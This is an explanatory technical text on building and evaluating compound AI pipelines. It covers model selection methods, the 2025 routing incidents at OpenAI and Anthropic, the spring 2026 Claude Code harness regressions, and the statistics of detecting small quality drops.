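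Sometimes a component looks harmful until others are in place. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a research assistant that searches and reads a group's own papers over several steps. On 199 questions, the full harness raised accuracy from 38.7% to 87.4%. But with every model tested, simply retrieving a fixed number of passages and answering from them did worse than using no retrieval. A team that added one component at a time and kept only improvements would have discarded retrieval. Because the full harness has 45 tools, the comparison doesn't show which of them retrieval needed.

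### Choosing by local scores: LLMSelector

There is a good case for separate selection too. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, report that a pipeline's performance often rises with the performance of each step while the others stay fixed. They compare this to computer hardware, where a better processor or more memory often makes the whole machine better. Their selection algorithm, LLMSelector, rests on three assumptions:

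- If one step does better on a task, the pipeline does at least as well on it.
- The candidates for a step keep the same ranking whichever models fill the other steps.
- A model that does better at its own step never makes another step do worse.

The algorithm needs training questions with known answers, and works as follows:

1. Start with a random assignment of models to steps, and give every training question its own copy.
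2. Take the next step of the pipeline in turn.
3. For each question, try every candidate model in that step while leaving the question's other models unchanged.
4. Score each candidate as d + γc. Here d is the verdict of a separate language model, the diagnoser, on whether this step did its job. The diagnoser reads every step's output, the final answer and the correct answer. The term c is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, and γ sets how much that counts.
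5. Keep the best-scoring candidate for each question, then find the assignment that is now the most common across all questions.
6. Return to the second instruction, and stop when the most common assignment has stayed the same for a full round or the budget runs out.

The work in each round grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the number of combinations grows exponentially. Chen and colleagues proved that the algorithm finds the best assignment for the training questions if the assumptions hold and each question has a unique best assignment. That last condition is severe because they score every answer as right or wrong, which means that exactly one assignment must solve each question. They acknowledge that the assumptions about rankings don't always hold, and rely on experiments to show that the algorithm works anyway.

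In one experiment, a pipeline's first step had to find a task by its ID in a long table, and its second step had to solve it. A typical task was "What is 48 + (10.9 > 10.11)?", where the answer is 49 because a true comparison counts as 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right task but got the comparison wrong, while Gemini 1.5 Pro always solved the task it received but often found the wrong one. With GPT-4o mini in both steps, changing the model in only one step did not raise the final score, so a search guided by that score got stuck at this local optimum.

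LLMSelector found a successful pair of models because its diagnoser gave Claude credit for finding the task even when the final answer stayed wrong. It then assigned Claude to the first step and Gemini to the second, and reached 100%, compared with 30% for the best single model used for both steps. Local scores worked here because Claude was better at finding the task whichever model handled the second step. In the invented table for the online shop, the ranking of readers depends on the writer, so no single local score for readers could be right with both writers.

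On four existing benchmarks, LLMSelector beat the best single-model pipeline by 5 to 9 percentage points. For example, it scored 95% against 89% on predicting the output of code. On two synthetic tasks, it won by 56 and 70 points. These results are good evidence that mixing models helps, but weaker evidence for the assumptions, because beating single-model pipelines doesn't show how close the algorithm came to the best possible mix.

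Some of the paper's examples look like exceptions to a fixed ranking. In one pipeline, three models proposed answers and three others debated them. With GPT-4o in all six places, the pipeline failed on a question because all three proposals gave the same wrong answer. LLMSelector used three different models as proposers, one of them proposed the right answer, and the debaters picked it. If one model were the best proposer regardless of the others, it should have filled all three places, but a proposer's value depended on what the others were likely to say.

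### Learning local scores from the whole pipeline: Optimas

In *Optimas*, Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer for each component to predict which of its outputs would help the pipeline most, instead of asking a language model whether the step did well.

To train the scorer for a component, Optimas runs the pipeline up to that point and samples two possible outputs, y₁ and y₂. It runs the rest of the pipeline from each, several times if the later steps are random, and averages the system metric. Call the output with the higher average y⁺ and the other y⁻. Training then minimises

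−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where x is the component's input, r is the scorer's rating and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the scorer rates the more useful output further above the other. In the shop's assistant, the scorer would learn to prefer short notes while writer A was in place, however many facts the long notes contained.

Optimas then picks a component at random and adjusts it to score higher on that component's own scorer. Depending on the component, this can mean trying new prompts, training the model's weights, or choosing a different model or setting. Optimas keeps the change only if the whole pipeline also scores higher on a small validation set. It then collects new pairs of outputs and updates the scorers, because a new writer may work better with different notes from the reader.

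The learned scorers agreed with the system metric on an average of 78% of pairs. GPT-4o, given 20 examples and asked to rate the outputs directly, agreed on 49.5%, which is about chance. This casts some doubt on LLMSelector's diagnoser, although the diagnoser's task is easier because its input includes the correct answer.

Wu and colleagues report that Optimas achieved an average relative gain of 11.9% over the best alternative on five pipelines. For two of them, the calculation doesn't use the highest alternative score in their results. Using that score for all five gives about 10.6%. The gains vary a lot. On a shopping task with 99 test users, Optimas got 24 right and the original pipeline got 21. On biomedical retrieval, Optimas raised the original pipeline's score from 40.7 to 50.5. It was the only method that improved all five pipelines.

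Local scoring still requires running the whole pipeline. Optimas used the equivalent of about 710 full runs per pipeline on average, ranging from 210 to 2,020. On the shopping task, about 120 runs went to training the scorers, 100 to updating them and 93 to validation, and training the models took another 6 GPU-hours. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues also ran LLMSelector on one task, medical questions. Optimas scored 69.1% on it after about 520 runs, and LLMSelector scored 67.9% after about 2,800.

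Optimas can also get stuck, because its convergence proof shows only that it reaches a point where no change to a single component would help. The shop's pairing of reader A with writer A is such a point. The scorers learn what works with the current components, so they would keep rating short notes above long ones, even though long notes work better with writer B. A search may find the better pair if it restarts from several different assignments or changes two components together.

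### When separate selection is safe

Separate selection doesn't require gains to add up. Let P(f) be the system metric for an assignment f, and let f with k in step i mean the same assignment except that model k fills step i. If k\* is the model with the best local score for step i, separate selection is safe when

P(f with k\* in step i) ≥ P(f with k in step i)

for every step i, every candidate k and every assignment f. In words, each local winner must be at least as good for the pipeline as its rivals, whatever models surround it. To see why this is enough, take the best possible assignment and replace its models one at a time with the local winners. No replacement lowers the score, so the local winners together are also a best assignment.

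Checking every assignment for reversals would require the full search that separate selection is meant to avoid. But a team can check where reversals are most likely, such as between a step and the one that uses its output, or between models whose answers a later step combines. For two steps, this means running all four combinations of the old and new models on the same questions. If changing one step's model helps or hurts depending on which model the other step uses, the team should choose those two models together and can still choose the rest separately.

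If each of five steps has one proposed change, testing the original pipeline, each change alone and each pair of changes takes 16 configurations, compared with 32 for every combination. Testing only these 16 can miss effects that need three or more changes at once. Measuring how two changes interact also takes a fair number of questions. At a success rate of about 70%, a score from 200 questions has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. An interaction combines four such scores, so its standard error is about 6.5 points if each score comes from different questions. Using the same questions for all four usually reduces that error, but a reversal of two or three points would still be hard to tell from noise.

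The team should then run the assembled pipeline and compare it with the original and with simpler versions. A total gain smaller than the sum of the separate gains may only mean that some parts overlap. If a simpler version does better, as the memory-only harness did on hard tasks, at least one part probably shouldn't be there. The result can change with the data, as it did when Levy and colleagues enlarged the document collection. Fischer and colleagues therefore include a test suite with their assistant, which a research group can rerun on its own papers after any change to the model, the collection or the harness.

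## Two routing failures in August 2025: ChatGPT and Claude

A pipeline can have a good model for every kind of request and still give poor answers if its router sends requests to the wrong place. This happened at two companies in August 2025. In ChatGPT, the switch between a fast model and a slower reasoning model failed for part of a day. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, a router sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones for about a month.

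ChatGPT's router had to judge how hard a question was, a judgment with no certain answer, while Anthropic's router only had to send each request to the right group of servers for its length.

### The broken switch in ChatGPT

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the name covered several models in ChatGPT. One answered quickly, another reasoned at length first, and a smaller version of each took over once a user reached the usage limit. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, a router chose between the models based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on data from real use, including when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct.

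The day after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been out of commission "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). He promised to change how the router made its decisions and to be more open about which model was answering.

OpenAI published little else about the cause. *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess* describes a router that kept choosing weaker models unless users added phrases like "think harder". A switch stuck on the fast model would produce that pattern, but OpenAI did not confirm this explanation or say how many requests were affected. The company also posted notices about GPT-5 errors on 7 and 8 August. IsDown's *Elevated error rates in ChatGPT conversation with GPT-5* (2025) and OpenAI's *Users encountering rate limit or model not found errors in GPT 5*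 (2025) don't mention the switch, so those errors may have been a separate problem.

OpenAI has explained other routing faults in more detail. In *Increased errors in the API* (2025), OpenAI blamed a wrong network rule for the failure of most requests to one of its main services for 13 minutes in June 2025. Sending a hard question to the fast model is a silent degradation, because the request still succeeds but the answer is worse.

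It is hard to tell how much of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from the switch. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that users were also upset about losing older models, and that some experts thought GPT-5 was not much of an advance. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, suspected that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, producing contradictions, but he couldn't confirm it.

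The router still caused problems after the repair. According to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), it raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% over four months, but it hurt daily user numbers because people preferred faster answers to better ones. In December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for users on the free plan and the cheap Go plan, but kept it for subscribers to the more expensive plans.

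### Short requests on long-context servers

A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing servers that would give Claude Sonnet 4 a window of a million tokens. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes how a bug began sending some short requests to these servers on 5 August, which made the answers worse. The bug initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic didn't explain why these servers gave worse answers to short requests, or how much worse they were.

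On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. The change unintentionally sent more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, twenty times the original share. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, and it reached all platforms by 18 September.

The routing was also sticky, meaning that after one request had gone to a server, follow-ups in the same conversation would probably go there too. As a result, a user who reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Lockwood, who keeps notes on Anthropic's disclosures about its systems, says the routing was sticky for efficiency, because a server can reuse work it has already done on the earlier part of a conversation.

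A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose a user sends 50 messages in five conversations of ten messages each, and 0.8% of routing decisions are wrong:

- If the router decides separately for each message, the chance of at least one wrong server is 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or about 33%. Four in five of the affected users get only one misrouted message.
- If the router decides once per conversation, the chance is 1 − 0.992⁵, or about 4%, but each affected user gets at least ten misrouted messages.

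The average is 0.4 misrouted messages per user in both cases, but sticky routing concentrates the harm on fewer people. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic didn't publish how many of them had long runs of misrouted messages.

### Why the evaluations missed it

An average score can hide a severe fault that affects few people. If a share p of users each lose d points of quality, the mean falls by p × d. For example, if 1% of users each lose 30 points, the mean falls by only 0.3 points.

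Such a drop is very hard to measure. Suppose a model normally answers 70% of test questions correctly, and a team runs one test before the fault and another after it, with different questions. Each run needs about 187,000 questions for a drop of 0.3 points to be twice its standard error. If the team could compare the affected users with everyone else, a drop of 30 points would meet the same standard with about 20 questions per group.

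Anthropic's routing fault became much larger than this by the end of August. If misrouting lowered the score on each affected request by 30 points (an invented figure), the mean score would have fallen by 0.24 points at first and by 4.8 points in the worst hour. About 760 questions per run would be enough to detect the larger drop, but only if they went through the same router as users' requests rather than straight to a correctly configured server, where scores would not drop.

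Before a release, Anthropic relied mainly on benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, along with spot checks by engineers and trial deployments to small groups. After the incident, it decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems to catch errors like the misrouting. This suggests the earlier evaluations had tested the models much better than they tested the path live requests took to reach them.

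Anthropic also found that Claude often recovered well from isolated mistakes. A coding agent might write a faulty line, see the error when it runs the program, fix it, and still pass the test. Sticky routing probably made recovery harder for real users, because their next message often went to the same wrong server.

The misrouting would have been easier to detect than its effect on quality. Without judging any answers, Anthropic could have counted the short requests arriving at long-context servers. ChatGPT's router had no such simple rule to check, but a sudden fall in the share of requests reaching the reasoning model would have been a strong warning.

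### Two more bugs at the same time

Two other bugs appeared on Anthropic's servers in late August. Both affected TPUs, Google's AI chips, which are one of the three kinds of hardware that run Claude.

| Fault | Models affected | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests sent to long-context servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, later on some platforms |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August |
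| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Faulty choice of the next token | Haiku 3.5 | Late August to 4 September |
| Faulty choice of the next token | Opus 3, probably | Late August to 12 September |

A wrong setting corrupted the output by occasionally giving high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Answers to English questions might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and programs sometimes contained obvious syntax errors.

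Claude writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token and then picking at random among the likelier ones. The fault in choosing tokens can be traced back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. The token was dropped because different steps of the calculation used numbers of different precision and could rank different tokens as most probable. In late August 2025, engineers fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary.

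But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. With some batch sizes and model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result. As in the cases Sculley and colleagues described, a correction in one place did damage because something else had come to depend on the old behaviour.

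Because three faults were active at once, user reports didn't point to one cause. Some people saw strange characters, others got weaker answers, and many noticed nothing. Complaints had begun in early August, when they were hard to tell from normal variation. They rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the load-balancing change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed two resolved bugs and credited detailed user reports with helping to isolate them, and the postmortem eight days later described three bugs.

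Besides running evaluations on its live systems, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions, added a test for unexpected characters before each deployment, and promised better tools for investigating user reports. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient. One commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) objected that the company was relying on more evaluations when it seemed to lack unit tests, which check a small piece of code against known answers. The criticism is reasonable for the token bug, since a test could compare the approximate method's results with exact ones, though it would have needed to cover the right batch sizes. A unit test of the model code wouldn't have caught the misrouting. Better routing checks also wouldn't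 have prevented the quality complaints of spring 2026, which Anthropic traced to changes in Claude Code and related products.

### Routers that keep choosing one model

A router can also fail without breaking down, by sending nearly every question to one model. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) tested routers on RouterBench, a set of questions with recorded answers and costs for 11 models. As the budget per question rose, several routers sent almost every question to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive of these now dated models. A perfect router, which knows every result in advance and picks the cheapest of the best-scoring models for each question, would have sent fewer than 20% of questions to GPT-4.

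*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, calls this pattern "routing collapse" and attributes it to small prediction errors that change the choice between nearly equal models. Lai and colleagues found that errors alone are not enough to cause it. When they added random noise to the scores of equally good models, the expensive model won about half the time. When they also gave stronger models a small fixed bonus, it won 79.3% of the time on RouterBench.

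Trained routers turned out to have such a bonus built in. Lai and colleagues split a router's score for model i on question x into two parts:

Sᵢ(x) = S̄ᵢ + rᵢ(x)

Here S̄ᵢ is the model's average score over all questions, and rᵢ(x) is the part that depends on the question. One type of router preferred the expensive model in 97.6% of comparisons where both models did equally well. Using only the averages raised this to 98.6%, while using only the question-dependent part lowered it to about half. The router had learned which model was better in general and preferred it even on questions where it was no better.

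Their remedy is to train a router to rank better answers first and to prefer the cheaper model when answers are equally good. On RouterBench, this router matched GPT-4's score at 89% of the cost of using GPT-4 alone. Of the seven existing routers they tested, five never matched that score, and the other two needed at least 97% of the cost of GPT-4 alone.

Collapse towards a cheap model can be more harmful. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the smallest model was the correct choice for 79.3% of the questions in one test set. The trained routers chose it almost every time, making little use of the question, and so scored about 79.3% on routing accuracy. On medical exam questions, a pipeline with a collapsed router answered 39.2% correctly, compared with about 83% if the router had always made the best choice. No real router could be expected to reach that ceiling, but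 routing accuracy is a poor guide to how well the pipeline performs.

Heavy use of one model isn't always a fault. Wang and colleagues found that commercial routers often sent most questions from one source to the same model, whatever their difficulty. But they also found that two or three well-chosen models were enough to come close to the best accuracy of routers that send harder questions to stronger models. These studies used fixed sets of questions, so they don't show whether a router in service drifts towards one model over time.

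### The same model from different hosts

Even when a router picks the right model, the quality of service may depend on which platform runs that model. In August 2025, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 16% in the worst hour on Anthropic's own platform and at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock, and it stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

Differences are likely to be wider for open-weight models, which any company can download and host. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied data from late 2025 on 29 hosting providers, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Listed prices were often close to the official ones, but speed, maximum context length, error messages and support for particular request formats varied more. Choosing among suitable hosts cut the cost of one model by 37.8% compared with using its developer's own service,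 and raised another's average output speed by about 90%.

Li and colleagues belong to the team behind AI Ping, the routing service that supplied the data, so they have an interest in showing that routing helps. They also didn't compare the quality of the answers, and they caution against assuming it was equal. A host may, for example, quantize a model, storing its numbers less precisely to save memory and computing time.

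Some differences between deployments do cause visible errors. Braintrust's *Context length error caused by wrong AI provider routing* describes a long request that fails because providers map the same model name to different deployments, and the request reaches one with a smaller context limit. The developer can find the provider in the request's trace and correct the mapping.

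## How three product changes degraded Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse at coding. The problem was in Claude Code's harness, the prompts and software around the model. Anthropic's routing and models were working properly, unlike in August 2025. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, which also affected two related products.

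| Change | Aim | Shipped | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Shorter waits | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Deleting old reasoning after a break | Faster, cheaper return to idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | Shorter output | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

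People chose all three changes, but they chose each one to improve a narrow measure such as delay or length, much as automatic selection does.

### Less reasoning by default

Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how much the model reasons. More reasoning generally gives better results, but it takes longer and uses more of the user's allowance. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default effort to high. Some users then found that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the interface seemed frozen.

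Anthropic lowered the default to medium on 4 March, knowing from its own tests that this gave "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency" on most tasks. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, called the setting a "sweet spot" for most users. He said a dialog had announced the change and let people opt out.

Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium. One user who replied to bcherny hadn't noticed the new default until output quality collapsed, and estimated losing perhaps a day of work. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April and called the switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff".

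The software worked as its designers intended. They had also correctly predicted from tests that quality would fall slightly, but the tests couldn't measure how much users would mind. The number of users who stayed on the medium setting was poor evidence of what they wanted, since many people never change a default.

### Reasoning deleted on every turn

The second change contained a bug whose effects depended on how Claude Code stores and resends a conversation. A language model retains nothing between requests, so Claude Code sends it the whole conversation again with each new message. This normally includes the model's earlier reasoning, so its reasons for particular edits remain available to it.

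The servers cache their work, storing it temporarily so they don't have to process all of this text every time. According to Anthropic's documentation on prompt caching, a server can reuse stored work only up to the first difference between a new request and an earlier one. It has to process everything after that point again, at a higher price. The stored work also expires if the session is idle long enough, normally an hour for subscribers.

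Returning to a long session after an hour could therefore count heavily against a user's usage limit. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* (2026) repeats an extreme example from Cherny, in which a user returns to a 900,000-token conversation and a single message consumes a significant share of that limit. Anthropic wanted to shorten such conversations by deleting old reasoning once, when the user came back. The stored work would have expired by then, so the deletion wouldn't waste any of it.

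Instead, this happened:

1. A user left a session for more than an hour and then returned.
2. Claude Code sent the next request with an instruction to keep only the most recent block of reasoning. The API, the interface through which programs use the model, deleted the older blocks as intended.
3. Claude Code should then have gone back to sending the full history. It kept sending the instruction for the rest of the session.
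4. On every new turn, the API deleted the reasoning from earlier turns. The model could still see what it had done, but less and less of why.
5. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, this started a new turn. The model then lost even the reasoning behind its current work.

Users saw the agent forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also caused cache misses, meaning the server couldn't reuse its stored work. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, deleting reasoning invalidates the cache from that point onwards.

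Suppose one turn contains 2,000 tokens of reasoning followed by 30,000 tokens of tool calls and file contents. If the reasoning stays, the server can reuse its work on all 32,000 tokens. If the API deletes the reasoning, the next request is 2,000 tokens shorter, but the server must process the other 30,000 again because they now follow different text. A change meant to save tokens could therefore increase the processing needed on every turn. Anthropic believes this caused the separate reports of usage limits running out too fast.

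The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by staff. Anthropic traced the bug to the intersection of Claude Code's conversation management, the API and the model's extended reasoning. The API deleted exactly what the instruction specified, so a test of the API alone would have found nothing wrong. To catch the bug, a test of Claude Code would have needed an idle session followed by at least two more turns, because the first turn after the break was correct.

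Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard for staff to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic and changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested public builds. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Anthropic described idle sessions as a corner case. Willison (2026) estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones, and counted 11 of them open at the time. One heavy user's experience doesn't show how common the habit is, but a benchmark that starts every task in a new session would never trigger the bug.

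### A word limit that made coding worse

Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor. Anthropic says this makes it smarter on hard problems but also uses more tokens. Before releasing the model, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. The line limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks, found no drop in performance on the evaluations it ran, and shipped the line with the model on 16 April.

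While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed individual lines from the prompt and measured the effect, a method called ablation. It also used a broader set of evaluations than before. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the word limits on 20 April.

Some evaluations could have favoured the limits. Anthropic writes in an article on testing agents that Claude Code's evaluations first covered narrow areas such as concision and file edits, and later more complex behaviour. A test of concision would score shorter answers higher, so an optimizer guided by it would have kept the new line.

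According to the postmortem, the limits hurt coding in combination with other prompt changes. They may have done little harm in an older prompt. Ablation can detect such a combination because it keeps the other lines in place. If S is the full set of lines and Q is the score, the measured effect of line i is

Q(S) − Q(S without i).

A test that added the line to an old prompt would miss its interactions with the other new lines. Lin and colleagues' tests of separate harness parts had this limitation.

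But removing one line at a time can miss harm that either of two lines is enough to cause. Suppose either of two instructions to be brief lowers a score from 70% to 67%, and having both lowers it no further. Removing just one leaves the score at 67%, so both look harmless. A team that suspects this has to remove both together to detect the harm.

Claude Code's prompt may have contained several brevity instructions. InfoQ reported that a user still found some there after the reversal. The user quoted the words "short and concise", which differ from the numerical limits and so may have come from another line.

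### Why the complaints looked like one vague decline

The lower effort setting and the caching bug were both active from 26 March to 7 April. If 80% of users had medium effort, 30% returned to idle sessions, and these were independent, then 56% of users would have had only the lower effort, 6% only the caching bug, 24% both and 14% neither. Users would have described different symptoms, and some would have seen no problem.

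Fixing one cause also didn't end the complaints. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, but users with idle sessions had the caching bug for another three days. Anthropic added the word limits six days after fixing that bug, so some users would have seen Claude Code improve and then get worse again. Anthropic had been investigating since early March, but it couldn't at first distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems.

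Outside evidence was also hard to interpret. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching code first to editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. bcherny replied that a February change had hidden reasoning from users, and that locally stored transcripts lacked it too. This is a good objection to measuring reasoning from those files, but it applies less to the shift towards early editing, which an analyst can see from the order of the tool calls.

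### How many runs it takes to detect a three-point drop

Small losses are hard to detect even when a team tests the right tasks. Suppose an agent solves 70% of tasks with the old prompt and 67% with the new one. The team wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the drop, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good. If all the runs are independent, each version needs

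n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,800 runs.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With only 500 runs per version, the chance of detecting the 3-point drop is about 17%. The margin of error is nearly 6 points either way, so finding no regression would be weak evidence against a 3-point drop.

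Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number, because some tasks are hard for both. Let b be the share of tasks that only the old version solves, and c the share that only the new one solves. The number of tasks needed, each run once with each version, is then roughly

n = 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)².

| Only the old version succeeds | Only the new version succeeds | Tasks needed |
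|---|---|---|
| 23.1% | 20.1% | 3,800 |
| 12% | 9% | 1,800 |
| 5% | 2% | 600 |
| 3% | 0% | 250 |

The net loss is 3 points in every row. The top row shows the results expected if the two versions' outcomes on the same task were unrelated. For paired pass/fail results like these, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points to McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the two versions got different results.

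The row with 1,800 tasks is probably the most realistic for one run per version. Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that pairing typically cuts the variance of the difference roughly in half. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), about 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference, but this assumes that a model's score on a question doesn't vary between attempts.

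A coding agent's score can vary between runs even when nothing has changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents ten times each on the same 500 coding tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings. A 3-point drop between two single runs could therefore be due to chance.

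Repeating the runs helps, especially when the versions are similar. In one case, Wang compared two models trained from the same starting point and found that the choice of tasks contributed only about a sixth as much error as the randomness of the runs. If the same held for a small prompt change, running 500 tasks four times with each version would be just enough to detect the 3-point drop, using 2,000 runs per version instead of 3,800.

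Anthropic's first evaluations may have missed the drop because they had too few runs, or because they lacked the kind of task that the word limits harmed, in which case more runs wouldn't have helped. The postmortem suggests the second explanation, since the drop appeared in one evaluation from a broader set. Anthropic didn't publish the number of runs, so the first remains possible. It also didn't say whether the 3% was in percentage points or relative to the original score. A relative drop of 3% from 70% is 2.1 points, and detecting it takes about 7,600 independent runs per version.

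Running more evaluations also produces more false alarms. If a line has no effect, 20 independent evaluations at the 5% level still have a 40% chance of showing at least one significant drop. Here the drop appeared with two models, so chance is a less likely explanation.

### What the remedies would have caught

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to continue testing the effect of each line. These measures would probably have caught the word limits, since Anthropic eventually found them that way. They wouldn't have applied to the effort setting or the caching change, because neither altered the prompt. Anthropic also began restricting model-specific instructions to the model they are meant for. That would have kept the word limits from affecting Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but not Opus 4.7.

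For changes that might reduce intelligence, Anthropic added soak periods, in which a change runs in limited use before a wider release, and gradual rollouts. These safeguards best suit the change to the effort setting, because Anthropic did not know how users would react to it. But users complained soon after the release, and Anthropic took a month to reverse the change. A slower rollout would have helped only if Anthropic had acted on the early complaints.

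A soak period could also have exposed the caching bug, if it lasted long enough for people to leave sessions and return. Comparing users with and without the change would then have shown extra cache misses. But Anthropic saw the change as an efficiency improvement, so the company might not have classed it as a risk to intelligence. A soak period would have been less useful for the word limits, which had already passed weeks of internal testing and caused a loss too small for a few users to notice reliably.

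Anthropic also wants more staff to use the exact public build. This would have removed some of the differences that hid the caching bug, though staff had missed it in public builds too. Better automated code review is more promising. When Anthropic gave its review tool the relevant code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 three weeks after the bug shipped, so the same review before shipping, with the older model, might have missed it.

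A narrower test would have taken fewer resources. Anthropic documents that the API's responses can include the number of reasoning turns it has deleted. A test could simulate an hour's break, send three messages, and fail if the API reported any deletions after the first.

Full evaluations are expensive to run on every release. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li et al., 2026) studied 35 releases of Qwen Code, another coding agent, with the model held fixed. The share of bugs the agent fixed did not improve significantly, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Every change to which the study traced a loss of quality had passed the project's automated checks. Changes to context management, the part of a harness where Claude Code's caching bug arose, were among those most often associated with losses.

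The evidence about individual releases is limited, because each was tested on only 50 tasks, run twice. With 100 runs per release, comparing two neighbouring releases would reliably detect only differences of more than about ten points. Testing every release for a 3-point drop with independent runs would take about 38,000 runs a week, because the project averaged ten releases a week.

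## How a short surge can leave an agent service stuck

Claude Code's caching bug made individual sessions slower and more expensive. When many agents share a server, cache misses in some sessions can also slow down the others. If the slowdown outlasts its cause, it is a metastable failure. Most evidence on these failures comes from cloud computing, but two experiments published in November 2026 produced them on servers running language models.

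### Stable, vulnerable and metastable states

Operators had many names for these failures, including retry storms and death spirals, before Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, described them within one framework. It has three states:

- In a stable state, the load is low enough that the system recovers by itself from any temporary overload.
- In a vulnerable state, the system handles its normal load, but a temporary overload can push it into failure.
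- In a metastable failure state, the system stays overloaded and its goodput, the rate of useful completed work, is very low.

The trigger is the event that causes the overload, such as a surge of requests or the loss of some servers. The sustaining effect is a feedback loop that keeps the overload going after the trigger has ended.

Suppose a database can handle 300 requests per second. If a cache in front of it answers 90% of requests, the two together can serve 3,000 per second. But if the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests per second reach the database, ten times what it can handle. The requests time out, so their results never refill the cache, and the failure continues at a load the system could handle before the cache emptied.

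Operators usually accept this risk because a system that could run safely without the cache would need ten times the database capacity. Charapko (2024) adds in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that the vulnerable state is sometimes impossible to avoid.

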